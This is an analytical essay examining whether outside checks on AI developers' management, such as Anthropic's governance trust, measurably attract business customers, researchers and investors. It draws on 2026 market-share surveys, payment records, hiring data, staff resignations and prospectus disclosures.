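The word "governance" is misleading here because purchasing departments usually use it to mean a supplier's rules about who can see data, how long the supplier keeps it and what records an auditor can inspect. A hospital can insist on all of these without asking who elects the supplier's directors.

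Purchasing guides concentrate on the contract. *Enterprise AI vendor selection framework*, a guide from the consultancy Atonement Licensing, covers indemnities (the supplier's promise to pay if someone sues the customer over intellectual property), data residency (the country where the supplier stores data), and the terms on which a customer can leave. Buyers also commonly ask for security certificates such as ISO 27001, which shows that an outside auditor has examined how a company manages information security.

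A founder-controlled developer could offer every item on that list, and a customer who has them has less need for a check on management. A buyer worried about something the contract doesn't cover, such as a future change to the acceptable-use rules, would ask who can change those rules, whether anyone outside management must agree, and how much notice customers would get.

The consultant Kai Waehner gives similar advice in *Enterprise Agentic AI Landscape 2026*, proposing that customers judge a supplier by how much they trust it and how hard it would be to leave. The theory of hold-up combines the same two considerations, but Waehner's proposal is one practitioner's recommendation, and companies may not follow it.

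Much spending never goes through these checks. A programmer who signs up for Claude individually, for example, is unlikely to have read Anthropic's charter. Menlo's annual survey of American buyers, *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), estimated that 27% of spending on AI applications began with individual users rather than a central purchasing process. The share could be close to 40% if it included employees who pay with their own credit cards.

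Other customers get their models through a cloud company they already use, so they deal mainly with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. But Wang and colleagues found that about 80% of large companies were comfortable using models hosted by the developer, up from about 40% in March 2024. Their trust rose while OpenAI and others were loosening their published safety commitments, which suggests that it rested on something other than those commitments, perhaps experience with the products.

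### Sales and market shares

In its S-1, Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 and more than 11,900 customers that each paid over $100,000 a year. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that existing customers, as a group, were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier.

Growth of that kind mostly reflects what happens after a customer has tried the product. Customers may have found Claude useful and then found more work for it. They may also have built more on it because they trusted the supplier not to exploit them, as the theory of credible commitment predicts. The retention figure is consistent with both explanations.

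Menlo Ventures estimates how companies divide their spending on APIs, which let their own software use a developer's models. The 2023 and 2025 figures below come from Tully and colleagues, and the latest come from Menlo's *2026* (2026).

| Developer | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 7% | 21% | 9% |

The two checked developers took 86% of this spending in 2026, up from 67% a year earlier. This rise does not by itself show that checked governance wins customers, because shares have also changed sharply at developers whose control stayed the same. Google's share tripled and then fell by more than half while Larry Page and Sergey Brin controlled the company. OpenAI lost almost half its share after 2023, the year of its board crisis, although a nonprofit controlled it before and after the crisis.

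Menlo's stake in Anthropic is a reason to treat its estimates with caution, because its method leaves room for judgement. Menlo asks buyers how they divide their AI work between models, weights the answers by company size, and checks the results against published accounts. Wang and colleagues, whose firm backs OpenAI, found in January 2026 that OpenAI had about 56% of large companies' spending. Each investor found the company it backs ahead. The samples also differed, because Menlo included start-ups, whereas Wang and colleagues left out the coding start-ups that buy large amounts of AI.

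Meta sells very little in this market. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese news article on Menlo's latest survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers, reports that Meta's Llama received 7% of spending on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Open models received only 4% of all model spending, so Llama's share of the total was about 0.3%. Menlo had blamed Llama's earlier decline on a disappointing release in April 2025 and the lack of a successor. Zuckerberg's control of Meta did not change during that decline.

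Chinese developers received 89% of the spending on open models. In late 2025 Menlo had described American companies as particularly cautious about Chinese models, but many evidently overcame their caution once the models were good and cheap. Open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens (the pieces of text that models process), while closed ones cost about $0.70. Customers who run an open model themselves also depend less on its developer, so they may still think trust matters but have less need to trust that developer.

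### Payment records

Payment records avoid some of the problems of surveys. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and handles invoices, publishes a monthly index of how many of its customers pay each AI developer. The index covers more than 85,000 American businesses and counts any payment for an AI product during the month (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). A company that spends $20 therefore counts as much as one that spends $20 million.

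In January 2026, 19.5% of these businesses paid Anthropic and 35.9% paid OpenAI (Kharazian, *Anthropic's breakout month*, 2026). By April, Anthropic led by 34.4% to 32.3% (Axios, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, 2026). Between those months, Anthropic released a strong new model, quarrelled publicly with the Pentagon and dropped its promise to pause. Any of these could have affected sales, but a firmer safety policy cannot explain the rise, because the policy became weaker.

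*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that by October, 44.8% of businesses were paying Anthropic, 40.6% were paying OpenAI, and 56.8% were paying for some kind of AI. The two developers' shares add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of businesses, or nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's customers, must have been paying both.

SpaceX's AI business had the fastest growth in October. The share of businesses paying it rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in a month. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, credits its coding product and its popular AI agent, and thinks it could rise as Anthropic did. Elon Musk's control of the company has not kept it out of the market, but it is still small, and a company can grow quickly while many cautious buyers avoid it.

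Only 4.5% of businesses in these records paid Google in January, but Morning Consult found Google's Gemini approved or in use at 55% of businesses of all sizes, more than any other platform. Ramp may miss many Gemini users because their employers get it as part of a larger software package. The two sources also cover different businesses, and a company can approve a tool without paying for it.

Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of what Ramp's customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic, and that most of that 1% are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Even if hospitals and law firms choose Claude for its governance, they probably contribute a modest share of its sales.

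### The warning in Anthropic's prospectus

In its S-1, Anthropic says its positioning on safety may attract business customers, but qualifies this with the words "to the extent enterprises are attracted". That wording would be true whether safety attracted thousands of companies or none.

A company lists risks in a prospectus partly because investors can sue it over a danger it failed to mention. Adding another takes little effort, so its lawyers have reason to include even unlikely risks. The same document has a section on risks from Anthropic's governance structure, so a reader who treated each warning as evidence would have to conclude that the company's governance both helps and harms it.

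A plain statement that customers chose Claude because of the trust would be stronger evidence, since investors could sue if it were false. Anthropic has been more direct in its publicity. Anthropic (2025) attributed its growth to its technical talent, "our focus on safety" and its research, which it said made its models perform well and reliably, when it announced a funding round. But the company was promoting itself to investors and customers, and it credited its safety work, not the trust.

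### Product quality as a rival explanation

The simplest explanation for Anthropic's sales is that its models were very good. Menlo summarizes its 2026 findings as "money follows capability", at least for now. Wang and colleagues found that executives who used Anthropic's models for programming and data analysis cited the models' rapid improvement.

Customers want the newest models. Those released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic must therefore keep releasing good models to earn its revenue, but the figure doesn't show whether customers chose it over OpenAI for quality. In Menlo's mid-2025 survey, 66% of respondents had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. A bank that chose Anthropic entirely because it trusted the company, and then upgraded whenever it could, would also spend its money on recent models.

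The slowdown that quarter is more informative. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue rose 47%, from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion. That was slightly above the preliminary figure of 45% but far below the previous quarter's 144%. Mowshowitz notes that many people disliked three successive versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's governance barely changed in those months, since the founders' special votes came only in November, so something other than governance must have slowed growth.

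Anthropic's own price cuts were not the main reason its revenue growth was below 144%. Anthropic estimated that lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, revenue would have been $17.6 billion and growth about 52%, still far below 144%. The true effect could be smaller, because lower prices may have led customers to use more.

But demand was weakening across the market, which makes it harder to blame Claude alone. SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an automated digest of a TechCrunch article, puts growth in AI spending at 1.5% across August and September, compared with 42% in July. In October, Kharazian found that spending on tokens rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that business is usually slow in the summer. Claude's quality probably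 explains part of the slowdown, but nobody has measured how much.

These figures also cast doubt on what buyers say about price. Large companies told Morning Consult that total cost ranked eighth among their concerns. Yet both leading developers cut their prices sharply, and open models' share of American companies' token use rose from 11% to 19% in a year. If buyers care more about price than they say, they may also be exaggerating their interest in security.

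Safeguards can count against a product when they interrupt people's work. When Anthropic released new models in September 2026, shortly before its listing, it told customers that they would see 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, and that some users would see about 60% fewer on cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was warning at the time that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks. Anthropic evidently thought customers would welcome fewer interruptions, though fewer false alarms can improve a product without making it more dangerous.

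Customers may also stay with a supplier because leaving is difficult. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on technical tests lasts six to twelve months, but argues that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is so deeply embedded in customers' systems that they would keep it even if a competitor had a better model. Kharazian, in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, argues instead that the switching costs between Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are very low. Both could be right about different customers. If Kharazian is right about most customers, those customers have little to fear from hold-up and little reason to pay for a check.

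Quality and governance are not entirely separate explanations, because the trust might have made Claude more reliable by changing what Anthropic's safety researchers did. But the founders were committed to safety research before the trust had any directors on the board, so the company might have done the same work without the trust.

### Shortlists

Defenders of checked governance can reply that companies consider only suppliers they trust, then choose among them on quality. The effect of trust would then be very hard to see in sales figures.

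Suppose 1,000 companies are choosing a supplier, and a check on the board raises the number that consider a certain developer from 500 to 600. The developer wins 40% of those companies when it has the best model and 20% when it has fallen behind. Falling behind therefore cuts its sales from 240 to 120 with the check, and from 200 to 100 without it. Sales halve in both cases, so anyone watching them would attribute the drop to the model. Yet the check raises sales by a fifth whether or not the developer has the best model. All 240 customers could also truthfully say in a survey that they picked the best model.

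Some data from August 2026 fit this pattern. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports a VentureBeat survey about platforms for building AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Anthropic had the highest ratio of companies considering its platform to companies using it. But only 17 of the 45 companies that used it (38%) made it their main platform, compared with 52 of 75 (69%) for OpenAI. Anthropic apparently finds it easier to attract interest than to become a company's main supplier.

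Trust is only one possible reason for that interest. Claude was well known among programmers, and Anthropic was constantly in the news before its listing. The measure also favors suppliers with few users, because it divides the number considering a supplier by the number already using it.

Being considered may not help a developer much either, because many companies try several models. Wang and colleagues found that 81% of large companies were testing or using models from at least three families. A check could make a difference only with customers that would otherwise have ruled the developer out. These are more likely to be banks, hospitals and government departments than technology start-ups.

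Developers could investigate this with records their sales teams probably already have. They could check how often buyers rejected them before testing a model, and what reasons the buyers gave. Anthropic could also look at its customers in the third quarter of 2026, when its models had fallen behind competitors' models. If banks and hospitals kept increasing their spending while start-ups moved to OpenAI, that would suggest something besides quality was keeping the banks and hospitals. Anthropic would then have to separate trust from the difficulty of switching, for example by comparing hospitals that had connected Claude to their records with hospitals that had only begun a trial.

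## Hiring and resignation records

A developer's staff know more about its governance than its customers do. They can see whether safety tests delay a release, and they can ask colleagues what happened the last time the board disagreed with management. Many AI researchers also worry about the technology and have a choice of employers, so if checked governance attracts anyone, it should attract them.

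### Who stays and who moves

The most useful recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten AI companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports how many such people each developer gained for each one it lost. The other figures in the table come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, and give the proportion of recruits still with their employer two years later, as Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025) explains.

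| Developer | Arrivals per departure, 2025 | Still there after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 67% |
| Meta | 3 | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 78% |

Anthropic leads on both measures, but retention at the other companies doesn't correspond to how they are governed. Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of a founder-controlled company, kept nearly as many recruits as Anthropic, while OpenAI kept only a few more than Meta. DeepMind's retention may be partly due to its noncompete agreements, which delay moves to rivals.

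The retention figures are also out of date. SignalFire's *State of Tech Talent Report* came out in May 2025, so the recruits it followed for two years had joined by about May 2023, before Anthropic published its full account of the trust in September 2023.

Zeki's ratios of arrivals to departures are newer, but fast growth inflates them. Zeki puts the annual growth in research and engineering staff at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. If each began 2025 with 100 such people and grew at that rate, Anthropic, with 22 arrivals per departure, would have hired about 159 and lost about 7, while OpenAI would have hired about 118 and lost about 21. Anthropic's ratio is almost four times OpenAI's, and growth accounts for only part of that gap, because Anthropic would still have lost about a third as many people.

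Anthropic's staff have also had little time to leave. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026), the investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that the median employee had worked there for about nine months. Few people resign in their first months, especially when they would forfeit valuable shares.

Analysts build figures like these largely from online profiles. They collect the employers, job titles and dates that people list, sort the titles into roles, and count a departure when somebody lists a new employer. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) draws on a database of more than 650 million people. Such data omit people who have no profile and don't show a resignation until the person updates their profile. They also cannot separate Meta's AI staff from its other employees, because LinkedIn does not list them separately. Above all, a profile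 rarely shows why somebody left.

The destinations of people who leave DeepMind are a little more informative. In the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta attracted more of them than OpenAI despite Mark Zuckerberg's control of the company. The recruiter Christian & Timbers has ranked American technology companies by how hard their staff are to poach, according to an August 2026 report by the Thai news site RYT9. Anthropic came first and OpenAI second, but Elon Musk's xAI came third.

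### Whether checked developers pay less

If researchers value checks on a developer, a checked developer should be able to hire them for less. Average pay shows little sign of this. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts Anthropic's staff costs for the third quarter of 2026 at $1.7 billion, or $107,000 per person per month. The Chinese news site DoNews reports that $1.1 billion of this was paid in shares, which works out at about $830,000 in shares per person per year.

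Fortune (2026) reported that pay in shares at OpenAI averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025. The difference does not establish that Anthropic's staff accept less, because accounts generally record shares at their value when the company grants them, and Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between February and May 2026. The engineer Gergely Orosz noted that Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other AI developer, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries*.

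Basic salaries are easier to compare because American employers must declare them when they sponsor a foreign worker's visa. In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $690,000 and OpenAI up to $530,000, according to Nguyen's *What top US tech firms pay their employees* (2025). The median salary for Anthropic's "members of technical staff", its usual title for researchers and engineers, was $315,000, according to Ellis' *Anthropic, PBC H1B Salaries* (2026). Meta offered most new hires between $150,000 and $250,000, and its top salary for a research engineer was $400,000, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta paid software engineers up to $450K* (2026). But Meta's filings include many people who do not work on AI, and they leave out shares and bonuses.

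Meta has offered far more to top researchers, including hundreds of millions of dollars to some who would join a new laboratory in 2025, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Defenders of checked governance could argue that Meta had to offer this much because nobody can overrule its founder, but Meta was also behind in the race, and the people it wanted already held valuable shares elsewhere. Founder control does not always require such high pay, since xAI hired people from Meta by promising promotion on merit and shares that would grow in value.

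A discount exists only if somebody accepts less than another employer would pay them, so people with two offers provide better evidence than averages. According to Fortune (2025), Dario Amodei said that many of his staff had turned Meta down, some without agreeing to talk to Zuckerberg, and that he had not raised their pay to keep them. As chief executive, Amodei has reason to praise his company, but this is still the best sign that some people at Anthropic would give up money to stay.

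Employees who stayed at Anthropic may have expected to make more money by staying, though. Suppose an engineer would forfeit $20 million of Anthropic shares by leaving, and Meta offers $60 million. If the engineer expects the shares to quadruple to $80 million, staying is the better choice even for someone with no interest in safety.

A pay discount would also save Anthropic little relative to its revenue. Its staff cost $4.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 15% of revenue. Paying everyone 10% more, roughly the value that Brazilian job seekers put on a statement about responsible business, would have cost another $480 million, or 1.5% of revenue. A few researchers who make the next model noticeably better could easily be worth more than that.

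### What attracts them

Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that people left because of large cash offers, frustration at Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before those companies went public. The Next Web (2026) observes that Google, already worth trillions of dollars, cannot easily match the appeal of those shares.

Research freedom mattered too. DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some papers and reorganised around Google's Gemini models, which disappointed people who had joined to do open-ended science. But Anthropic and OpenAI also keep much of their research secret, so a wish for freedom is a better explanation for leaving DeepMind than for joining either company.

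Researchers also follow one another. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon joined him. Such moves could magnify a small effect of governance. If one admired researcher chooses a developer because they trust it, and three friends follow to work with that researcher, trust has led to four hires, although three of the four would truthfully say it had nothing to do with their decision.

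Anthropic itself puts most weight on its mission. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), all its applicants go through a culture interview, and one recalled being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. A check on management would only work as intended if staff could accept such a decision, particularly as employees have special votes that can help overrule the trustees.

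The interview is a weak test by Spence's reasoning about signals, because an applicant who wants the money can easily claim not to care about it. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching before their interviews. Amodei has reportedly questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

A recruit who believes in the mission but fears that management will abandon it has reason to care about governance as well. In Business Chief's *Dario Amodei*, Amodei describes staff as having "faith that everyone else there is working for the right reason". Someone with that faith has little need for a governance trust, at least while the same people are in charge.

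Some accounts of why people leave cite concern about who holds power. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports, citing several former employees, that Anthropic's seven founders quit OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders neglected safety and could not be trusted to control such a powerful technology, though personal conflicts also played a part. A nonprofit already oversaw OpenAI when they left, so this formal check had not reassured them.

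When co-founder Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind in August 2026, some of its engineers feared that the barrier protecting the laboratory from its parent company was breaking down, Fortune (2026) reported. Google disputed this. But engineers attributed their colleagues' departures to poaching, poor results on coding tests and shares in rivals.

A fall in applications to Anthropic after its listing would be hard to attribute to governance. The founders gained their special votes at the listing while the company's stated mission stayed the same, but two other things also changed. Recruits could no longer join before the shares were public, and Anthropic's market value fell from about $1.76 trillion on the first day to nearer $1 trillion by late November. Either change could put off applicants who had never thought about the trust.

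### The resignations of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had joined Anthropic from OpenAI, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He left after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Giving them up made his warning more credible than an interview answer, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

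Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors. He expected it to do so later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners", and he thought it might skip steps in its oversight. He doubted that the company would keep to its safeguards once they put it at a competitive disadvantage. A check that researchers trusted to hold under pressure ought to have eased this doubt.

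Some who stayed agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). In November Axios wrote that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models.

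David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left the company and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On 8 October the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which made no exception for companies with trustees or a nonprofit parent.

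Anthropic also fell out with former allies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now helps run a standards organisation, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He said many researchers he knew thought it was the company most likely to get everyone killed. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems that build more powerful ones. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety first and making developers compete on safety.

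These events make it hard to argue that checked governance reliably satisfies the people who care most about safety. They do not establish that checked developers are less safe, because a company that hires people worried about safety should expect more protest resignations. Even a reckless developer would have none if its staff weren't worried. Researchers have also left Google over safety, and Google employees joined those of OpenAI and Anthropic in public campaigns on AI policy, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026).

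### Staff as enforcers

Employees who joined a developer because of a promise can make that promise expensive to break. Suppose that a developer has 1,000 researchers, that losing one costs it $10 million in delay and replacement, and that dropping a safety promise would bring in $300 million. If 1% of the researchers would leave in protest, dropping the promise would cost the developer $100 million, leaving it with a net gain of $200 million. If it has recruited people who care more about the promise, and 5% would leave, the departures would cost $500 million and the developer would be $200 million better off keeping the promise.

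Outsiders who know this have a reason to believe the promise even if the charter does nothing to protect it. But these employees would also make it just as hard to drop a rule that turned out to be a mistake. A founder-controlled developer that hired them would be bound in the same way.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and there is little sign that staff penalized it for doing so. Over the year that Zeki examined, about half of which came after the change, Anthropic was still the most common destination for people leaving DeepMind. Some researchers may have stayed away or left without explanation, but anyone who objected had few better places to go, because competitors had loosened their promises too.

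Paying employees in shares weakens their threat to leave. An employee who resigns early forfeits shares, as Coxon did, and one who stays loses money if a cautious decision lowers the share price. Employees can even oppose a check on their company, as in November 2023, when most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless its board reversed a decision.

The employees most willing to resign over a broken promise also tend to leave first, and the company then no longer faces the threat of their resignation. If many people followed Bengio's advice, the frontier companies would lose the staff most likely to resist the next weakening of a safety policy. Those who stayed would probably be easier to manage and less useful to customers who rely on staff to resist such changes.

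Anthropic's listing makes it easier for long-serving staff to leave, because they will be able to sell their shares. Some will leave because they are rich, and others because they disagree with the company. Their online profiles won't show which, so outsiders won't be able to tell whether staff are holding the company to its commitments unless Anthropic asks people why they are leaving and lets someone independent publish the answers.

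## Prices and terms set by investors

Investors who dislike a developer's governance can pay less for its shares, or refuse to invest until the developer changes it. Their conditions are better evidence of what they think of its governance than the price they pay, because investors who set a condition have to say what they want changed. The price also depends on their guesses about growth, costs and competitors.

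### OpenAI's restructuring

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. A nonprofit controlled the business at the time, and a cap limited how much investors could earn. According to news reports, the new investors could take their money back or renegotiate the price if OpenAI did not restructure as a for-profit company and lift the cap within two years.

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, set a tighter deadline. In the spring of 2025 it agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI at a valuation of $300 billion, but the total could fall to $20 billion if the company had not changed its legal structure by the end of the year.

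OpenAI first proposed that the nonprofit give up control and keep only a shareholding. In May 2025, after talks with two state attorneys general, it announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. SoftBank still invested, and it paid the rest of its investment in December, after OpenAI completed the restructuring in October. Investors got ordinary shares with no cap on their returns, while the OpenAI Foundation kept the power to appoint every director.

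This suggests that the cap bothered investors more than outside control of the board did, which makes sense because most of the expected value of such an investment can come from a small chance of a very large return. Suppose a stake costs 10 and has a 10% chance of growing to 300, and will otherwise be worth 5. Its expected value is 34.5. If a cap limits the stake to 100, the expected value falls to 14.5. A cautious board would have to reduce the stake's expected value by more than half to cost investors as much.

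SoftBank's decision to go ahead with its investment is weaker evidence that the Foundation's control cost OpenAI nothing. SoftBank may have wanted to end the nonprofit's control but concluded that the attorneys general would never allow it. It had also fixed its price when OpenAI was worth $300 billion, and by October employees were selling shares at a valuation of $500 billion. By withdrawing, SoftBank would have given up shares worth roughly two-thirds more than it was paying for them.

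### xAI's public benefit status

Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. Citing state records, CNBC reported in August 2025 that the company had dropped this status by May 2024 without announcing it. xAI raised $6 billion later that month, so new investors may have asked for the change, but no reported term of the funding required it.

Even if they did ask, they were not objecting to an outside check, because public benefit status gives outsiders no power over directors and Musk already controlled the company. The episode is better evidence of how easily a company can drop that status. A controlling founder could do so quietly, whereas Anthropic or OpenAI would need approval from a board that outsiders largely or wholly appoint.

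Other investors have evidently accepted the form. OpenAI adopted it in October 2025, and The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) noted that Anthropic was about to become the most valuable company to use it.

### Anthropic's funding and listing

In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. The trust could already fill most of the board, but the outside investors had some protection. According to loops, the charter said that if Anthropic issued certain kinds of stock without the approval of the director those investors elected, provisions against diluting their stakes would take effect. An earlier version of the charter went further and required either that director or 61% of the board to approve matters listed in a secret agreement.

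Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The company had priced them at $83, above the expected range, giving it a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The sale initially raised $81.3 billion. Anthropic (2026) put the final total at $93.5 billion, after the banks running the sale used their option to buy more shares. About $1.9 billion of that went to existing shareholders.

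Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of shares in a private sale. They also paid $83 a share, although their shares have no vote on general matters. This does not show that investors are indifferent to governance, because a public shareholder's vote is worth little when the founders hold 50.1%, and most of the seven also profit from Anthropic's growth by selling it chips or computing capacity.

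These companies protect their interests through contracts. Zinner reports that AMD, a chipmaker, had promised to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips, and that other suppliers' contracts cover what happens if Anthropic fails to pay its rent. None of the terms Zinner describes concerns the trust. About $12.5 billion of the private sale came from financing that Google and AMD had already promised, so only $13.5 billion was a new commitment.

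Anthropic may have avoided conditions like SoftBank's because it was in a stronger position, rather than because investors liked the trust. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year when it accepted its investors' terms in 2024. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed its S-1 and still had $131 billion, by Mowshowitz's count. It faces enormous computing bills, but a company with that much cash can turn down an investor who wants the charter rewritten.

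### Whether investors wanted founder control too

The founders received their special votes at the listing, so the $83 share price reflects both the trust and founder control. Investors may tolerate the trust itself, or they may accept it only because the founders have enough power to restrain it.

The May funding round supports the first explanation. Investors put in $65 billion when the founders had no special votes and no one outside the company could be sure they would get any. Two weeks later, PitchBook still listed founder control and whether the trust would keep its status among the questions that only the prospectus could settle. Investors who considered founder control essential would probably have insisted on it before valuing Anthropic at nearly a trillion dollars. However, they may have expected the founders to get it later, since special votes are common when technology companies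 go public.

How Anthropic divided the votes also suggests that the founders wanted them more than the investors did. The trust kept its four seats, but outside investors lost the seat they had filled, and the founders' share now determines who gets it. Investors worried about an overcautious trust would have been better protected by more votes of their own. Lichtenberg notes that big investors have fought special voting shares for years, but that the companies they most want to own are especially likely to use them. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic's founders asked for control because they were in a position to get it.

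Founder control may still have reassured some buyers. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, and they can overrule the trust with the employees' help. Investors who agree may see the trust as a formality until most of the founders have left. If so, the high share price is evidence that investors will accept a check they expect to be weak, and the price could fall if the trustees turned out to be strict.

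### What Anthropic told investors about the cost of caution

Anthropic told investors that it had delayed the first stage of training a new model by more than a month while it improved its defences against theft of the model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). This disclosure is more informative than most of the prospectus because it describes an actual event rather than a possible one.

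A month's delay can be expensive at Anthropic's rate of growth. Revenue rose by almost half in the third quarter of 2026, or more than 13% a month. If the delay had held back all growth by a month, revenue for the quarter would have been about $15 billion instead of $17 billion. The real loss was probably smaller, because existing models kept selling and staff may have made up some of the time.

Checked governance may not have caused that cost. A founder-controlled company also has good reason to stop competitors from stealing an expensive model, and it might have accepted the same delay. We could attribute the $2 billion to the trust only if we knew that Anthropic's managers would have gone ahead had the trust not existed.

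Anthropic also warned that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than competitors', which could hurt revenue. It added that directors' duties to other people and to the company's public purpose might conflict with shareholders' financial interests and affect the value of the shares. Like other prospectus warnings, these only weakly support the handicap argument.

The list also includes the opposite danger. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) quotes a warning that Anthropic's models might advance too quickly for the company to put adequate safeguards in place, which could lead to accidents, government intervention and damage to its reputation. An investor who takes both warnings seriously might want a stricter or more relaxed trust, depending on which danger seems greater.

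Refusing customers can also hurt a developer's business. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" even if it wins in court. Anthropic said that customers might delay or drop purchases, or ask for additional protection in their contracts. So a public refusal could make some customers trust Anthropic less, at least as a supplier.

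Ortutay counted 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's 335-page prospectus, compared with 38 in SpaceX's, which had more than 250 pages. Anthropic's lawyers may have been more thorough, and a company that talks constantly about the dangers of AI would find it hard to omit them, so the extra length does not show that investors consider Anthropic riskier. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus understated both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. If so, some shareholders may have bought shares in a company more willing to sacrifice profit than they realised.

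### The comparison with SpaceX

SpaceX went public five months before Anthropic, with Elon Musk in control. *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives SpaceX's proceeds as $75.0 billion, or $86.25 billion including the banks' option, at a valuation of $1.765 trillion. Before the banks took up their option, Anthropic raised about 8% more than SpaceX, but at a valuation 15% lower. It raised more because it sold a larger share of the company, about 5.4% compared with SpaceX's 4.2%.

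Neither comparison reveals much about governance, because SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet access. Investors who bought SpaceX shares were betting partly on Anthropic, its competitor with checked governance, because Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX. *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) reports that the payments could reach $3.1 billion a month.

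Comparing only the AI businesses excludes the rocket business but creates other problems. PitchBook divided each developer's valuation in June 2026 by its estimated annual revenue at the current rate of sales.

| Developer | Valuation | Annual revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $965 billion | $47 billion | 20.5 |
| OpenAI | $852 billion | $25–33 billion | 26–34 |
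| xAI, within SpaceX | $250 billion | $3.2 billion | 78.1 |

xAI's $250 billion valuation is almost four times as high relative to revenue as Anthropic's, which a critic of checked governance could cite. But that valuation was set in xAI's merger with SpaceX, when Musk controlled both companies, not by outsiders bidding for shares in xAI alone. xAI's revenue was also tiny, so its valuation depended almost entirely on what people thought it would become. OpenAI's ratio is also higher than Anthropic's, although a nonprofit appoints OpenAI's whole board.

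### Analysts on a governance discount

Axios expected that investors would be most likely to value Anthropic at a discount for its public benefit status if that status became prominent again, as it arguably had during the Pentagon dispute. This is plausible, because investors may give little thought to a duty to humanity until Anthropic loses a contract over it.

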